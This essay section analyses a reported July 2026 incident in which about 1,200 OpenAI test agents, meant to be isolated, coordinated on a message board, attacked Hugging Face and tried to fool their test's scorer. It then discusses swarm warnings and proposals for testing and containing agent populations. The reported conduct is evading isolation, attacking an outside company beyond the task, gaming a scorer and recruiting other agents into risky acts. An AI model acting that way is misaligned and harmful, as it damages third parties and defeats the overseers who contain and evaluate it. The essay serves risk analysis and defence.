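### What 1,200 agents did together

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is the best evidence so far on what large numbers of agents can add. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a hacking test and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Many were accidentally given impossible tasks. According to METR, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board in five days. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

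More than 50 agents joined the board within a few hours of its first message. METR looked at 533 agents that were active there around the time the attack began, and over 90% of them soon took part in it. The agents divided up the work by sending each other assignments. One coordinator sent about a tenth of these, and the agents that received them often passed parts on to others. The agent that created the board had handed its work to this coordinator as its computing budget ran down, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), so a project could outlast the agent that started it.

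METR concluded that the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even over a very long run. Some of the group's experiments were likely to ruin the task of whichever agent ran them, so an agent working only for itself had little reason to try them. In the group, recruiters found agents with little budget left and pressed them to take the risk for everyone else's benefit. Crawley and Tanaka's model does not include this advantage, since extra members in it only make the search larger.

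The incident also shows that a large population can still fail. The agents wanted a general way to fool the automated scoring of their test, but never found one in the period METR studied. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the expected answers, but they believed the scorer would check how they had got them. METR understands that no such check existed, so the simple cheat would have worked. Hundreds of similar agents made the same mistake and spent days trying to get around the supposed check. They also came into conflict and duplicated work, and METR found it hard to tell how much of their coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

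The agents were not a rogue population, because they ran on computers OpenAI controlled. The board gained members, and Crawley and Tanaka count recruiting running systems as growth. But every recruit was an agent OpenAI had started, and the group could not replace its losses once OpenAI's runs ended. Many runs ended at about the same time early on July 12, including those of all the main coordinators METR had identified, and activity against Hugging Face fell sharply.

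The incident involved very little of the world's compute. At 0.05 to 8 H100-equivalents per agent, 1,200 agents would use 60 to 9,600 H100-equivalents, or at most 0.05% of the 20 million that chip designers had sold by the end of 2025. Investigating the incident probably took more compute. OpenAI used AI to search over 7 billion log entries, which took millions of chip-hours and cost between $4 million and $15 million, according to Fortune (2026). Even at 8 H100-equivalents each, 1,200 agents running for five days would use only about 1.2 million chip-hours. The comparison is rough because the investigation covered more than these agents, but it suggests that defenders may need far more compute than a rogue population just to find out what it has done.

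### Amodei's warning about swarms

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thinks that a more capable group with similar aims could have caused a catastrophe. In September, he warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked machines. He thought this could do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and that the scale would keep increasing if AI became more powerful without the necessary safeguards. He proposed slowing the improvement of AI models so that safety work could keep up.

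His period runs from March to September 2027, so nobody can yet say whether he was right. Damage of hundreds of billions of dollars would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, but Sourbut estimates that cybercrime and malicious software already cost more than that each year. A botnet of that kind might therefore be very costly without being catastrophic. It would become a catastrophe if it also disabled things that people need to survive, such as electricity, for a long time.

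Security experts were divided. Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, quotes Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify, who considers taking over the whole internet nearly impossible because it runs on so many different networks and technologies. Greg Notch of Expel called the idea "far-fetched" and said such predictions skip the steps between concept and reality. The agents in the July incident were taking a hacking test with their safety classifiers switched off, so released models may behave differently.

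Others thought a swarm could do great harm without controlling everything. Rahul Madduluri of Doppel said persistent swarms could already cause many billions of dollars in damage by compromising only a few widely used software providers. This is more convincing than the claim about the entire internet, because one shared weakness can expose thousands of organisations at once.

Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, made the most useful objection, which is that an AI swarm needs models and a lot of compute, while an ordinary botnet costs its owner almost nothing to run once it has hijacked the machines. A company can cut off a swarm that uses its commercial model, and somebody has to pay for the chips if the swarm uses an open-weight model instead. Lee called this "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". In Crawley and Tanaka's terms, the need for compute lowers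 κ, because fewer of the machines a swarm breaks into can support a new member. The ability to cut off access raises μ.

The need to pay for compute would constrain a rogue population less if it stole that compute, since the machines' owners would then pay for it. Small models that run on household devices would weaken this constraint further, although they would also be slower and less capable. How much protection the constraint provides therefore depends on how good a model can run on unmonitored hardware.

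Amodei's proposal also drew criticism that had little to do with swarms. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but objected to letting the industry regulate itself, particularly when Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic's commercial stake is a good reason for outsiders to check its claims, but it doesn't make the warning less likely to be true.

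In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI will likely be among the best tools for defending against carelessly built or misused AI. He also outlined a law under five headings: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators working inside companies, limits on the speed of self-improvement, and slower progress at the frontier. None of these headings refers to how many agents a company runs at once.

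### Testing populations at scale

Crawley and Tanaka propose controlling the number of agents as well as their ability. Under *population pacing*, a company would add agents gradually and measure how their joint abilities changed at each step. It would keep the population below the estimated critical size and re-estimate that size for each new model. *Ecological red teaming* would test directly whether a population could add members and sustain itself, for example by copying its weights elsewhere.

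OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids, but its published results for groups of agents on cybersecurity tasks stop at 16 agents. It has therefore already used a population hundreds of times larger than any for which it has published cybersecurity results. The tasks are different, so this doesn't show that the 10,000 agents were dangerous.

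Extrapolating from small groups would not be reliable enough. Suppose testers give groups of 16 agents 100 attempts in total and 10 succeed. The true success rate could easily be 7% or 13%, which would make the critical size in the example about 1,200 or 180 instead of 463. Uncertainty about β would widen the range much further. Companies would therefore have to test groups of several hundred agents directly, which is expensive on hard tasks.

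A developer can measure how success changes with group size in its own laboratory, but it can't measure μ and κ there, because they depend on how quickly hosting companies notice stolen accounts, how many machines have known flaws, and how many of those machines could run the model. Governments and security companies are better placed to estimate μ and κ, and would need to combine their estimates with the developer's results.

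The tests would also be risky, since the July swarm formed during a hacking test. A system that can contain one agent may not contain a thousand that share what they learn about it, so a company would need to strengthen its containment each time before adding more agents. It would also need to monitor how the agents communicate and be able to stop all of them at once.
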